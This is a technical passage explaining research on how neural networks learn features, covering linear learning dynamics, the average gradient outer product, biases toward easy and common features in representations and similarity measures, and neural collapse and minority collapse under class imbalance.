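These equations build on three earlier works. *Make Haste Slowly* and similar papers trace the study of linear networks with hidden layers to Baldi and Hornik in 1989 and Fukumizu in 1998. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, then solved for the whole course of training in these networks. The networks can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, but their weights multiply one another, so the weights change nonlinearly during training.

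Saxe and colleagues use singular value decomposition to split the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs into modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output with a strength *s*. The network learns each mode along an S-shaped curve, in a time proportional to 1/*s*. If a hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, it ends up with only the strongest modes, so limited capacity can remove a weak correlation even without weight decay.

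The exact solution assumes squared-error loss, a tiny learning rate, and "whitened" inputs, which are rescaled so that all input directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. It also assumes that the weights start small and that each mode starts in its own direction in the hidden layer, equally strong in the weights before and after that layer, so the modes never interfere. The one-pattern network above does not use whitened inputs. Its input varies more when the pattern is more common, which is why the network ends at full strength instead of at *s*.

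To check how much these assumptions matter, Saxe and colleagues simulated a linear network that started from small random weights. They trained it on 32 items with 1,000 attributes each, generated from a branching tree, much as species inherit traits. The curves came close to the formula, as did those of a network with a nonlinearity, though the researchers warned that the nonlinear network's match probably depends on the problem. According to the 2023 review *Neural networks*, a 2019 analysis showed that the same mathematics reproduces general patterns in how children acquire concepts, such as learning broad distinctions before finer ones.

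Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, conclude from many such analyses that networks learn the strongest components of a task first. Smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier gradients and weight decay all strengthen this tendency. Large initial outputs can prevent it, in which case the network reduces its loss through tiny changes spread over all its weights, and its hidden representation stays close to its random starting point. Theorists call this "lazy" training, as opposed to "rich" training, in which the representation changes. The formulas for learning speed apply to rich training. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate one with three. The loss fell whether they scaled the network's output down or up, but the weights grew and gathered around the three target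 directions when it was scaled down and barely moved when it was scaled up.

### The average gradient outer product

Networks with nonlinearities rarely have an exact solution, so researchers have looked for a rule that relates a trained layer's weights to the directions that matter for the output. For a network with a single output *f*, the gradient ∇*f*(*h*) lists how fast the output changes with each number in the vector *h* that enters the layer. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) collects these gradients over the training data:

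$$\text{AGOP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix on both sides by a direction *z* of length one gives the average squared rate at which the output changes along *z*. In the waterbird network, the waterbird score minus the landbird score is 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.5. Its gradient is (2, 1) for every input, so

$$\text{AGOP} = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

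The 4 belongs to the webbed feet and the 1 to the background.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that training makes *W*ᵀ*W* proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP), where *W* is the layer's weight matrix. For a direction *z*, *z*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*Wz* is the squared length of *Wz*, which measures how strongly the layer passes on that direction. Under this proposal, a layer therefore amplifies directions in proportion to their effect on the output. They called it the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). Later versions allow *W*ᵀ*W* to be proportional to a power of the AGOP.

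The two-layer linear network follows the rule with a power of one half. If it has a separate hidden direction for each pattern, each pattern's entry is *u*² = *a* in *W*ᵀ*W* and *a*² in the AGOP. Both entries are larger for patterns that appear more often in the training data. With a decay of 0.05, the pattern in 90% of the examples has entries of 0.94 in *W*ᵀ*W* and 0.89 in the AGOP, while the pattern in 10% has entries of 0.50 and 0.25.

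Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the rule on networks with five hidden layers and 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing. Both steps make the learned part easier to see. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.97 and 0.998.

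The matrix can also reveal what a classifier relies on. One network detected lipstick with 91% accuracy, but the AGOP and the weights both pointed to pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test picture with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27 points, to slightly above chance. The researchers also argue that the rule explains why networks favour simple features. Changing a simple feature that closely tracks the label changes the output a lot, so the layer amplifies that feature further. But a correlation measured after training doesn't establish that the feature's effect on the output came before its amplification.

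*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the ansatz holds for linear networks with *L* layers, with a power of 1/*L*, if the initial weights of neighbouring layers are balanced. With weight decay, the initial weights don't need to be balanced, because the layers become balanced during training. In nonlinear networks, the ansatz can fail even when the network's predictions are exactly right.

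Their counterexample has two inputs and two ReLU neurons, and it adds up the positive parts of the inputs. Its matrices are

$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{AGOP} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and no power of the second is proportional to the first. If an engineer adds a third neuron that receives both inputs but has an output weight of zero, *W*ᵀ*W* becomes proportional to the AGOP. The network's output is the same in both cases, so whether the rule holds can depend on weights that have no effect on predictions.

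Tansley and colleagues also show that a network can match a target function closely and still have a very different AGOP, because adding a tiny, high-frequency ripple to a function barely changes its values but greatly changes its gradients.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, offer a rival rule that they can prove in a few lines. At the end of training with weight decay *λ*, the gradient of the total loss with respect to *W* is zero, so *λW* plus the gradient of the ordinary loss is zero. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ from the left and applying the chain rule gives

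$$\lambda\,W^{\top}W = -\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g_i\,h_i^{\top}$$

Here *hᵢ* is the vector that enters the layer for example *i*, and *gᵢ* is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to it. This formula multiplies the remaining error signal by the representation, whereas the AGOP multiplies the output's gradient by itself. In the one-pattern network, the formula reduces to *p*(1 − *a*) = *d*, the same balance that weakened the rare pattern.

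The two rules differ most on features that matter only for rare inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a dataset in which nearly every input is (1, 1, 0, 0) and about one in 100,000 is a random combination of four numbers. The correct output is 0.02*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄. For the common input, changing *x*₃ or *x*₄ alone has no effect, so the AGOP, which averages sensitivity over the training data, is concentrated on *x*₁ and *x*₂. The trained weights are instead concentrated on *x*₃ and *x*₄, whose product has a coefficient 50 times as large. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between the weights and the AGOP was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the new formula.

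This is an extreme case. On two standard image datasets, both the new formula and the AGOP correlated with the trained weights, though the new formula matched them better in most layers. A learning algorithm using either rule averaged about 85.1% accuracy over 120 tabular datasets, compared with 83.7% for the same method without feature learning. The new formula applies more narrowly because it requires weight decay and holds only at the end of training. Its correlation with the weights was low for most of the run, so the AGOP is more useful for following a network as it learns, though only as an approximation. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives conditions under which weights and gradients align, mainly for fully connected networks with a single output.

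### How a concept gets a consistent direction

A linear probe needs a feature to be represented strongly and in the same direction across contexts. For coloured shapes, Yang and colleagues measured this consistency of direction as the cosine of the angle between the circle-to-square vectors for red and blue objects, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. In 2026 they solved exactly for how this cosine changes during training in a linear network.

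The representation splits into a part that depends on shape, a part that depends on colour and an interaction between the two. The interaction separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares, an XOR pattern. It adds to the shape vector for one colour and subtracts from it for the other, so the two resulting vectors point in different directions. The cosine between them is (1 − *ν*)/(1 + *ν*), where *ν* is the strength of the interaction divided by that of shape.

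Each part grows at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets, much as a common pattern grows faster than a rare one. If training continues long enough, the cosine settles at

$$\cos_{\text{final}} = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

where *ν*ₓ and *ν*ᵧ are the ratios in the inputs and the targets. With *ν*ₓ = 0.25 and *ν*ᵧ = 0.04, the square root is 0.1 and the final cosine is 0.82. If the targets simply report shape and colour, *ν*ᵧ is zero and the vectors become parallel whatever the inputs look like.

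The cosine can be higher during training than at the end. When shape is stronger than the interaction in the data overall, the network learns shape first, and the vectors stay nearly parallel until it learns the interaction too. Smaller initial weights make this phase longer. How well a probe works across contexts may therefore depend on when training stopped as well as on the data.

As networks get deeper, their representations depend less on the inputs and more on the targets. With *L* hidden layers, the inputs have a weight of 1/(*L* + 1), so inputs and targets count equally when there is only one. This explains why deeper networks represent shape more consistently when the labels are cleaner than the pictures. In small ResNets, the highest cosine fell as Yang and colleagues increased the initial weights, and the final cosine rose with depth, as the theory predicts. ReLU networks depend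 more on the inputs. Even when the targets contain no interaction, and under further symmetry assumptions, the networks' vectors become parallel only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than shape.

The theory simplifies by assuming that the readout is always the best possible one for the current representation and that all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common. It therefore shows how correlations affect a concept's direction, but not what happens when one combination is rare.

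### Equal accuracy, unequal representation

A network can represent some features more strongly than others even when each is needed for a separate output and the network gets all the outputs right. Lampinen and colleagues found this in 2024 in networks they trained to report an easy property (the value of one digit) and a hard one (whether the sum of four others is odd, i.e. their parity). The remaining digits were noise. All digits were independent, so neither property helped to predict the other, and each had its own output.

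The researchers measured a feature's strength by linear regression. If *φᵢ* is the representation of input *i*, *φ̂ᵢ* the prediction from the feature alone and *φ̄* the average representation, the share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \varphi_i-\hat{\varphi}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \varphi_i-\bar{\varphi}\rVert^2}$$

For a property with two values, the explained variance equals *q*(1 − *q*)*D*², where *q* is the share of inputs that have the property and *D* is the distance between the average representations with and without it. The easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Because variance depends on squared distance, this tenfold difference corresponds to a roughly threefold difference in distance. The readout can compensate for the hard property's smaller distance with larger weights, which is why accuracy was perfect on both.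 Consistent with that smaller distance, a smaller change to the representation was enough to flip the network's answer about the hard property.

The gap kept widening after the network had learned the easy property. The variance explained by the easy property continued to grow, especially while accuracy on the hard one was improving fastest. The linear theory explains which feature is learned first, but not the final imbalance in these networks. Its modes grow independently, so it doesn't predict this continued growth. It also doesn't predict that learning order has a lasting effect, because without weight decay every pattern ends at full strength.

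#### Learning order and the many ways to compute parity

To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard property alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap in how much variance the two properties explained, but the easy one still explained more. Training on the easy property first changed little, because networks learn it first anyway.

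A second cause is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways, which isn't true of an easy one such as the value of a single digit. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods produce different intermediate features, and the measure for the final property misses much of their activity.

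To count all the activity related to the hard property, the researchers predicted the representation from the combination of its four digits, which has 16 possible values. When the network had learned both properties together, the easy property still explained much more of the representation. When it had learned the hard property first, this gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard property explained slightly more. So the bias towards the easy property comes from both learning order and the variety of ways to compute the hard one, and neither fully explains it alone.

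#### Prevalence and position

Properties present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common properties earlier because they in effect receive more gradient updates.

Part of this gap arises because explained variance depends on how common a property is. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 for a property present in half the inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth, so the rare property would explain only 36% as much variance even if the network separated the two values of both properties by the same distance. The measurement shows that a rare property is harder to see in the latent space, but it overstates how much less the network has learned to separate its values.

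The researchers trained transformers with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one after another. In each of 128 datasets, the model had to answer eight questions about a string of letters, in an order that varied between datasets. Features that the model had to report earlier generally explained more variance in the decoder's last layer, but the order made little difference in the encoder.

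The number of possible answers also affected how strongly a feature was represented. In transformers trained on artificial English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. Each possible noun has its own score in the readout, so the representation has to keep many nouns distinct.

#### Where the pattern reverses

The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object in a picture. Plain convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly after the final pooling step. ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they too had learned colour first. When the pictures contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, ResNets also favoured colour and texture over shape.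 In that setting, the differences in strength nearly vanished by the last hidden layer.

The training method can also reverse the bias toward easy features. Dropout randomly switches off units during training. When moderate dropout was combined with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the easy feature dominated earlier in training, but the hard one had a slight advantage by the end. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, a simple property of the first bracket explained the most variance near the output, while nesting depth explained the most in the encoder.

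In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues describe the biases as a fairly general result of feature learning, and cite a study that found similar biases in larger networks trained on natural images. The exceptions support the weaker conclusion that easy and common features usually take up more of the latent space, but how much more depends on the layer, the architecture and the output format.

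### Why principal components and similarity scores mislead

Many methods for examining a latent space treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few components to simplify a network or to plot its representations. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy property but no better than chance for the hard one. Beating chance on the hard property took at least four components. In networks trained on more easy properties, the hard one appeared in even later components.

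Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without matching their neurons. It measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. A feature that separates inputs widely will dominate both lists.

Suppose a network separates inputs by 3 along an easy property and by 1 along a hard one, with the two directions at right angles. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the hard property are then 1 apart, pairs that differ only in the easy property are 3 apart, and pairs that differ in both are √10, or about 3.16, apart. Across the four kinds of input, these pairwise distances have a correlation of 0.998 with those of a network that represents only the easy property, and −0.44 with those of a network that represents only the hard one. If the first network separated inputs equally along both properties, both correlations would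 be 0.5, although it computes both properties in either case.

Trained networks gave the same kind of result. A network trained on both an easy and a hard property scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even score as less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy properties. A high similarity score may therefore mean only that two networks share their simplest or most common features.

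The amount and quality of the training data also affect these scores. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. They counted two representations as similar if inputs that were close together in one tended to be close together in the other. For a two-layer linear network with more examples than input dimensions, the score depends on a correlation *ρ*:

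$$\rho = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + 1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the targets, and *α* is the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With equal signal and noise, the similarity *ρ* is 0.91 for *α* = 11 but only 0.09 for *α* = 1.1. A similar formula for smaller samples gives 0.17 for *α* = 0.5, so a network can become less similar to its twin when both receive more data. Similarity is lowest near the point where the network has just enough capacity to fit every training example. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and with real datasets, and more similar networks didn't always predict new data better.

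Using a different measure may not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they compared representations by angle instead of distance. A measure that ignored variance altogether would give noise as much weight as signal, because only two directions in the last hidden layer of their small network affect its two answers. Sparse autoencoders, which split a representation into many features, are susceptible to the same bias. Their training minimises the squared error of the reconstructed representation, and missing a low-variance feature increases that error only slightly.

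Interventions can confirm that a feature affects the output, but researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose which features to test. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effect of another. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing fully what the network does, then looking for the representations behind each behaviour. In their small network, this would quickly show that the dominant feature can't account for the parity answers.

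Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate result looks meaningless to someone without the key, yet the computation is correct. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and neural networks probably have reasons to use more readable formats, but it proves that a system can, in principle, use information that no simple probe can find.

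Unequal representation can also affect what a network learns next. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues took representations from networks that had learned both properties and trained new classifiers on them to predict a label that depended partly on each property. Both properties predicted the label equally well. When they were only weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them about equally, but as both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results. When properties compete to predict a single label, a difference in their variance can therefore lead to a difference in predictions. There is also a theorem in which a shortcut prevails over an XOR rule.

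## How class imbalance bends the last layer

When every class has the same number of training examples, the last layer of a well-trained classifier settles into a symmetric arrangement. Class imbalance distorts this arrangement. In a simplified model, researchers can calculate the exact distortion and the point at which rare classes merge.

### Neural collapse on balanced data

A network often classifies all its training examples correctly long before its loss stops falling. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens to the last layer if training continues and the classes are equally large. They called it neural collapse. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, list its four properties:

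1. The last-layer vectors of all training examples in a class shrink to one point, the class mean.
2. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are all the same angle apart, and this angle is as large as possible.
3. Each class's row of readout weights, its classifier vector, points the same way as its class mean.
4. The network therefore assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean.

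With *K* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(*K* − 1). Three class means are 120° apart, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron, 109.5° apart.

These properties describe the training examples. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) cites experiments on standard image datasets in which the test images did not collapse to their class means.

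### A model with free feature vectors

The layers of a deep network interact in ways that are too complicated to solve, so theorists remove most of them. They discard the feature extractor and let the last-layer vector *hᵢ* of each training example be any vector at all. Training then chooses these vectors and the readout *W* together, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{loss}(W h_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i\rVert^2$$

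Here *N* is the number of training examples and *yᵢ* is the correct class of example *i*. Theorists call this the unconstrained feature model, or the layer-peeled model when the lengths of the vectors are capped instead of penalised. They justify it on the grounds that a large network has enough weights to map its training examples almost anywhere. The penalties stand in for weight decay, which keeps the vectors from growing without limit. Fang and colleagues proved that the best solution for balanced classes has all four properties of neural collapse.

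The simplified model includes the labels but not the images, so it can describe where the training examples end up but not where the network will put a new input.

### Equal scores from unequal vectors

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, solved this model for imbalanced classes when the penalties are very weak. In that limit, the problem is to find the shortest vectors that put the correct class's score at least 1 above every other score:

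$$\min_{W,H}\ \tfrac12\lVert W\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert H\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_{y_i}-w_c)\cdot h_i\ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } c\neq y_i$$

The rows of *W* are the classifier vectors *w_c*, and the columns of *H* are the feature vectors. For *k* classes that come in two sizes, common and rare, every optimal solution gives the same scores, *WH* = *Z*. The label matrix *Z* has one row per class and one column per training example, with entries of 1 − 1/*k* for the correct class and −1/*k* for all others. The researchers proved this by rewriting the problem in terms of the scores alone and showing that *Z* has a smaller sum of singular values than any other score matrix that meets the constraints.

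The correct score is therefore exactly 1 above the others for every training example, rare or common. Nothing in the scores reveals the imbalance. It appears in the lengths and angles of the vectors, which follow from the singular value decomposition *Z* = *V*Λ*U*ᵀ:

$$WW^{\top}=V\Lambda V^{\top},\qquad H^{\top}H=U\Lambda U^{\top}$$

With four classes of 50, 50, 5 and 5 examples, *Z* has 110 columns, each with one entry of 0.75 and three of −0.25. Its singular value decomposition splits it into three contrasts between classes. The contrast between the two common classes has a squared singular value of 50. The contrast between the common pair and the rare pair has one of 27.5, which is the average class size, and the contrast between the two rare classes has one of 5.

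A contrast gets its strength from the product of a classifier coordinate *a* and a feature coordinate *b*. The classifier coordinate appears once, but the feature coordinate appears in every example's vector, so *n* examples add *a*² + *nb*² to the total squared length. If *ab* must equal 1, this sum is smallest when *a*² = √*n* and *b*² = 1/√*n*. Contrasts that involve many examples therefore get large classifier coordinates and small feature coordinates. In the four-class example, the vectors are:

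| Class | Classifier vector | Feature vector |
|---|---|---|
| Common 1 | (1.88, 1.14, 0) | (0.27, 0.22, 0) |
| Common 2 | (−1.88, 1.14, 0) | (−0.27, 0.22, 0) |
| Rare 1 | (0, −1.14, 1.06) | (0, −0.22, 0.47) |
| Rare 2 | (0, −1.14, −1.06) | (0, −0.22, −0.47) |

The dot product of a classifier vector and a feature vector is 0.75 if they belong to the same class and −0.25 otherwise, apart from rounding. But the classifier vectors have length 2.20 for the common classes and only 1.56 for the rare ones. The two rare classifier vectors share a large second coordinate, which separates them from the common classes, and differ only in the smaller third coordinate. They are about 85° apart, while the two common vectors are 117° apart.

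The rare classes' feature vectors, by contrast, are longer than the common classes' (0.52 against 0.34), and the angle between them widens to 130°. Long feature vectors add little to the total when only five examples have them. Someone who examined only the readout might conclude that the network hardly distinguishes the two rare classes, although their features are farther apart than those of any other pair.

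The formulas of Thrampoulidis and colleagues give these angles for four classes as the imbalance grows:

| Angle between | Balanced | 50 to 5 | 500 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two common classifier vectors | 109.5° | 117.3° | 118.4° |
| Two rare classifier vectors | 109.5° | 85.4° | 55.9° |
| Two rare feature vectors | 109.5° | 130.4° | 150.3° |
| A rare class's classifier and feature vectors | 0° | 22.5° | 47.2° |

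Most of the change affects the rare classes. When half the classes are common and half are rare, the classifier vectors for the rare classes are at right angles to each other if each common class has exactly seven times as many examples as each rare one, however many classes there are. With only two classes, the arrangement stays symmetric at any ratio. In this model, a shortage of waterbirds would therefore not make the last layer asymmetric in a network that only separates waterbirds from landbirds.

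### How closely real networks follow the prediction

Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, on three ten-class image datasets: CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Five classes were common and five rare, with ratios up to 100 to 1. As training continued, the last layer moved closer to the predicted arrangement and was consistently closer to it than to the symmetric one. The prediction also explains an earlier observation that common classes have longer classifier vectors.

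The match was weaker at 100 to 1, and weaker for feature vectors than for classifier vectors. Most of the mismatch in the features came from the rare classes. There is therefore less evidence that the feature vectors of rare classes spread apart, as predicted, than that their classifier vectors move closer together.

The theorem describes the best solution, but Thrampoulidis and colleagues could only conjecture that gradient descent reaches it. With imbalanced data and more than two classes, the label-matrix solution is also exact only as the penalties approach zero, and stronger penalties can bring the rare classes much closer together. With balanced classes, the arrangement is the same for every penalty that doesn't reduce all the vectors to zero.

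### When rare classes merge

In 2021, Fang and colleagues found that the rare classes' classifier vectors can become identical, which they called minority collapse. The network then gives every rare class the same probability, whatever the input. They first saw this in numerical solutions of the layer-peeled model, where the angle between rare classifier vectors shrank as the imbalance grew and reached zero at a finite ratio. They then found the same effect in trained networks, including a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 with seven common classes of 5,000 images each. Its rare classes' vectors merged fully only at a ratio of 5,000 to 1, when each rare class had a single image.

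*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the gradient to explain why the classifier vectors of rare classes merge. Each training step pulls a classifier vector towards the features of its own class and pushes it away from those of all other classes. For a rare class, the pull comes from a few examples and the push from almost the entire dataset. Two rare classes receive nearly the same push, so their vectors move in nearly the same direction.

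Different penalties explain why the two accounts of imbalance seem to disagree about when this happens. Fang and colleagues observed merging at finite ratios, although their proof covers only the limit of an infinite ratio. In the solution of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the angle reaches zero only in that limit, and the network classifies every training example correctly at any finite ratio. Thrampoulidis and colleagues read the 2021 experiments as showing that the rare classes merged at a ratio of around 100 with a weight decay of 0.005, but only above 1,000 with a weight decay of 0.0005.

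Hong and Ling found the exact threshold for the free-feature model, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose the rare classes have merged. Take two of them, with *n_B* examples each, and add a new direction in which their classifier vectors have small coordinates *a* and −*a* and their feature vectors have *b* and −*b*. For each of the 2*n_B* examples, the correct score rises by *ab* and the other class's score falls by *ab*, which lowers the example's loss by about *ab*. The average loss falls by 2*n_B* *ab*/*N*. Meanwhile, the penalties rise by *λ_W* *a*² + *λ_H* *n_B* *b*², which is at least 2*ab*√(*λ_W* *λ_H* *n_B*). Separating the two classes lowers the total only if

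$$\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H} < \frac{\sqrt{n_B}}{N}$$

If the combined penalty on the left exceeds the threshold on the right, the rare classes merge. This is the same balance between gain and decay that removed rare patterns from the two-weight network, applied to whole classes. The threshold is always positive, so the rare classes can't merge at any finite imbalance ratio when the penalties approach zero, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues found.

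Hong and Ling tested the threshold by training ResNet-18 on five CIFAR10 classes with 500 images each and five with 100, which gives an *N* of 3,000 and a threshold of 10/3,000, or about 0.0033. The average predictions for the rare classes merged at a combined penalty of 0.0033, as predicted. The prediction also held with three common and seven rare classes, where the threshold is 0.0045.

In another test, they fixed the penalty at 0.005 and the rare classes at 100 images each, then added images to the five common classes. The rare classes merged at about 300 images per common class, a ratio of only 3 to 1. The theory was less accurate about the penalty at which all ten classes would merge. With three common classes, it predicted 0.0102, but the networks merged all ten between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

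To match the theory, Hong and Ling penalised the last-layer vectors directly and turned off ordinary weight decay. Engineers normally penalise only the weights, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that no clear rule converts a weight-decay setting into the penalty in the theoretical model. The formula explains why stronger penalties and larger common classes cause merging, but an engineer can't plug in a weight-decay value to find out whether a network is at risk.

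The loss function determines what merging looks like. Liu (2024), in *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under Imbalanced Data*, analysed the same kind of model with squared error and, in the simplest case, no constant terms in the readout. Each class then has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Write *λ* for the combined penalty √(*λ_W* *λ_H*). Liu's solution gives the examples of a class with *n* members a correct score of

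$$1-\frac{\lambda N}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where perfect training would give 1. With *N* = 3,000 and *λ* = 0.002, a class of 400 scores 0.70 and a class of 100 scores 0.40. At 36 examples the score reaches zero, and the classifier and feature vectors of any smaller class vanish too. The threshold is the same as Hong and Ling's, but the rare classes disappear instead of sharing a vector.

Hong and Ling also argue that imbalance matters less as a dataset grows with its class ratio fixed. They prove that the average scores approach the symmetric pattern of *Z* if the penalties shrink in proportion to 1/*N*. They add that the classifier and feature vectors become symmetric too, but this contradicts their formula for those vectors, because it weights each class by the square root of its size. In the label-matrix solution, classes of 5,000 and 500 produce the same angles as classes of 50 and 5.

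### Perfect on the training set, wrong on new images

A network can correctly classify every training example from a rare class and still misclassify nearly all new examples from that class. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 25,250 CIFAR10 images at each imbalance ratio, until it made no errors on training images from the rare classes and almost none on those from the common classes. They then tested it on equal numbers of new images from every class.

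| Ratio | Training images per common class | Training images per rare class | Test error, common classes | Test error, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2,525 | 2,525 | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 to 1 | about 4,210 | about 840 | 11.3% | 41.1% |
| 10 to 1 | about 4,590 | about 460 | 10.6% | 58.8% |
| 100 to 1 | 5,000 | 50 | 9.7% | 98.1% |

The five "rare" classes were slightly easier than the others when all classes were the same size. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, the network got 98.1% of their test images wrong, while random guessing among ten classes would get 90% wrong.

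The bent geometry alone can't explain the errors on rare classes. With the same imbalance ratio and number of images, the error on these classes was 6% for handwritten digits and 29% for clothing, although the predicted angles are identical for all three datasets. In the four-class example, the rare feature vectors are farther from the boundary between their two classes (0.47) than the common ones are from theirs (0.27). If new inputs were scattered equally widely around every class mean, the network would therefore confuse the two rare classes with each other less often than the two common ones.

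The more likely cause is that the feature extractor doesn't map new inputs from rare classes close to their class mean. With only fifty photographs of a class, a network may fit each one separately without learning what they have in common. The unequal readout could then add to the errors, because common classes have longer classifier vectors and a feature vector pointing in an arbitrary direction will usually score highest for one of them.

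In the table, rare classes have fewer images as the ratio rises, so the results mix the effects of scarcity and imbalance. Fang and colleagues separated the two by keeping each rare class at five images in CIFAR10 and six in Fashion-MNIST. They compared networks whose common classes had equally few images with networks whose common classes had 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes was lower when the common classes had more images, sometimes below 10%, and the networks labelled many rare images as common classes. So extra data for some classes can reduce accuracy on others whose data haven't changed.

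Even complete minority collapse would barely lower overall training accuracy, because the rare classes, like the smallest group in Waterbirds, make up so little of the training set.

### Fixing the readout or reweighting the data

Under neural collapse, the classifier vectors for balanced data form a symmetric arrangement. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed fixing the readout in that arrangement from the start and training only the feature extractor, so the classifier vectors can't merge. They proved that in the free-feature model, the features of every class line up with that class's fixed classifier vector, however uneven the class sizes are.

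They also replaced the usual loss with a squared one that only pulls features towards the correct classifier vector. The usual loss also pushes features away from the other classes' vectors, which they argue is unnecessary when the readout is already right. They report faster training and significantly better accuracy on several imbalanced datasets. But the proof covers only the training examples. With weak penalties, an ordinary readout already gives those examples equal margins, so the theorem doesn't explain why accuracy on new images should improve.

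Oversampling repeats each rare example *r* times. Reweighting instead multiplies the loss on each rare example by *r*, which has the same effect on the average loss if the average is rescaled to match. Fang and colleagues proved that, in the layer-peeled model, repeating rare examples *r* times is equivalent to having *r* times as many of them. If *r* equals the imbalance ratio, the symmetric arrangement returns.

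The test used Fashion-MNIST, with 6,000 images in each common class and six in each rare class. The last column gives the best result among repetition rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Network | Common classes out of ten | Accuracy on rare classes, no repetition | Accuracy on rare classes, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% |
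| ResNet-18 | 3 | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 34.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 7 | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Overall accuracy also rose in all six cases, by 1 to 19 percentage points. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best rate by its test accuracy.

A rate of 1,000 would make the classes equally large and in theory restore the symmetric arrangement, but it was never the best rate. Very high rates reduced accuracy on new images even though they moved the rare classifier vectors farther apart. Hong and Ling suggest using their threshold to choose a rate just high enough to prevent merging, which would also save computation. Repetition adds no new images, so the feature extractor still has only six examples of each rare class to learn from.

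## How word frequency and co-occurrence shape the latent space of language models

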